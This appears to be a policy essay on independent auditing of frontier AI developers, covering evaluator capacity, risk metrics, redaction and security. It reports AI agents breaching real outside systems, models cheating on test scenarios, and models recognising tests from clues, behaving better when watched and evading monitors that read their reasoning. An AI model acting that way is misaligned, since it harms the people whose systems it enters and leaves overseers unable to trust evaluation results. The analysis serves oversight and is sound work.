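Very few people do outside testing of frontier models. In one case, two and a half people worked for eleven weeks, or about half a year of one person's work. That was enough to examine one question at one company, but not its computer security, its defenses against misuse or how it decides whether to release a model.

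In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Teams of that size at six developers would require 36 people, and METR's website lists 27 technical staff. Other organizations could supply more, but developers compete for the same people. In bank supervision, examiners' training and experience seemed to matter more than their number once there were enough of them to do the work properly, but frontier AI evaluation does not yet have enough evaluators.

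### Measurable targets: missing

An auditable target needs a threshold, a repeatable measurement and a known link to the harm. No target for the severe risks of frontier AI has all three. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, makes a similar argument in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She notes that companies don't make standardized safety claims that an auditor could clearly verify or refute, and that no settled methods exist for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control.

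Anthropic's threshold of a factor of two shows how hard it is to meet even the first two conditions. The threshold is clear, but METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, so a developer and an evaluator could both work honestly and disagree about whether it had been crossed. No one knows whether danger rises sharply at two, three or some other number.

Leading indicators, most obviously the number of incidents that developers disclose, could fill part of this gap. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. These incidents plausibly share causes with a larger disaster, because both would involve an agent ignoring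 limits while pursuing a goal.

The counts of 19 and four are not comparable, because the companies counted different kinds of events and may differ in how much people use their agents and how closely they watch them. A developer that has 40 incidents a year and notices and publishes half of them will report 20, while one that has 100 and notices and publishes 5 percent will report five. If an auditor rewarded low counts, developers would have a reason to look less carefully for incidents, as factories do when regulators judge them by recorded leaks.

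The delay before a developer tells the people affected is harder to manipulate, because those people also have a record of when they were told. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, but the government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). An auditor could check such delays across all of a developer's known incidents, but would miss any incidents the developer never noticed.

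Cheating rates are better for comparing models, since an outsider can give every model the same tasks. Gray Swan, a security company, published results from 25 scenarios in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8 percent |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1 percent |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0 percent |
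| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9 percent |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8 percent |

The differences in cheating rates are too large to dismiss as a quirk of one or two tasks, and cheating is common enough to measure quickly. But the rates for Google's two models are nearly 55 percentage points apart, so they describe individual models, not how carefully a company manages risk. Developers may also start training their models on similar scenarios now that the results are public. Cotra warns that it is already hard to tell whether training has made models safer or only better at the tests. No one can yet check whether cheating rates predict catastrophes.

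### Advance notice: partly met

Evaluators who work inside a company for months can observe its ordinary work as well as what it does on days it has prepared for. Anthropic says that embedded evaluators will be able to watch models during training, follow decisions about them and speak directly to staff. This access has some of the benefits of a surprise visit, but Anthropic is only one developer and can withdraw it. In METR's pilot, by contrast, the companies knew about the assessment beforehand and chose what to provide.

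A model may recognize that it is being tested even when the company had no warning of the test. This is called evaluation awareness. A test scenario can contain clues, such as a company with an implausible name, unusually tidy files, or a password left where a dishonest agent could easily use it. A model that has learned what tests look like may then follow the rules more carefully than it would in real work.

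OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which describes the model's tests, contains a current example. According to passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), the model showed more signs of knowing that it was being evaluated, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. This makes its low cheating rate harder to interpret. If a model recognizes 90 percent of tests and never cheats in those, but cheats in 8 percent of the tests it takes for real work, its measured rate will be 0.8 percent, while its rate in real work will be 8 percent. GPT-6.2 Astra may simply cheat less than other models, but the cheating rate alone can't rule out that it cheats less because it recognizes the tests.

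If a model behaves well only during tests, an auditor's results can be accurate but unrepresentative, as when a restaurant cleans its kitchen for an inspection. The restaurant has to know the date and pay for the extra cleaning, whereas a model can recognize a test from its contents and change its behavior every time with almost no effort. A model may also do this without anyone intending it, while Volkswagen deliberately designed its software to detect emissions tests.

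Models can also mistake a real environment for a test, and can then do real damage if they treat tests as harmless. In the four cases Anthropic disclosed, its models had been told that they were in a simulation, but an error had connected them to the internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) found that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

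Unlike a restaurant inspector, an auditor of an AI model can run the same test thousands of times with small changes. It could remove the most obvious clues that a scenario is a test and see whether the model behaves worse. If cheating rose from 1 percent to 6 percent, the first figure would have been too low. If it stayed at 1 percent, the model might still have noticed subtler clues, so the auditor would also need records of the model's real work.

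### Publication: partly met

Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that METR can publish its conclusions about Anthropic without the company's permission, though Anthropic can require redactions. METR can disclose that Anthropic has required redactions and say whether its own findings depended on the redacted material. Its November report includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is much better than unexplained redactions, but readers still have to trust METR's judgment on the most important points.

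The pilot had weaker disclosure rules. A company could withdraw without public notice before approving the use of its information, so readers can't know whether one did. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions. It also removed some interesting supporting details without telling readers. These rules made it easier for companies to take part, but they favor any company with something embarrassing to hide.

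One developer's openness can also mislead readers. METR has published several criticisms of Anthropic, partly because Anthropic let it read private material. A company that refuses such access will receive fewer specific criticisms, even if its risk reports are worse. Readers who compare how much each developer is criticized may therefore think worst of the one that disclosed most. Requiring all large developers to give evaluators similar access would largely fix this.

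News coverage can omit an evaluator's caveats. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) described Anthropic as developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's estimate was for well-specified tasks, and METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. An evaluator can at least put the range next to the main number.

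### Why developers limit access

Developers worry that thieves will steal their secrets from evaluators. In a security update, METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models in March 2026 and probed its systems in May. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. The concern grows as evaluators work with more companies, because one break-in might expose several developers' secrets.

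Evaluators can reduce the danger by keeping less information on their own systems. METR's team at Anthropic, for example, uses Anthropic's computers. METR also sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and restricts details of unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to the models by code names (METR 2026). Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of an audit team read the most sensitive material, on the company's premises, or having an AI system analyze it and pass on only a summary. The summary would be useful only if the auditor could check that the developer had not influenced the AI system.

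Secrecy is a harder problem. Anthropic said it made the November redactions to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a serious reason, because publishing a method for speeding up AI research could worsen the risk METR was studying. But a company also has commercial reasons to hide the same information, and an outsider can't tell which was the reason for a particular redaction.

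Someone who has read the full text could judge whether each redaction was necessary. METR (2026) did something similar in March, when it read an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and reviewed the redactions. Somebody else, such as a government institute, should judge the redactions in METR's own reports. Brundage and colleagues would give full reports to a company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which could give legislators the hidden evidence without publishing it.

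Staff time and money are weaker reasons for limiting access at the largest developers. METR reports that staff at each company in its pilot put in substantial effort, and these people have other urgent work. But a standard list of documents would save much of the effort now spent negotiating each assessment separately. Anthropic also evidently has the money, since the investment it expects to make alongside Accenture works out at $200 million or more a year. A company that can invest on that scale can afford to give several evaluators access, including some it did not choose.
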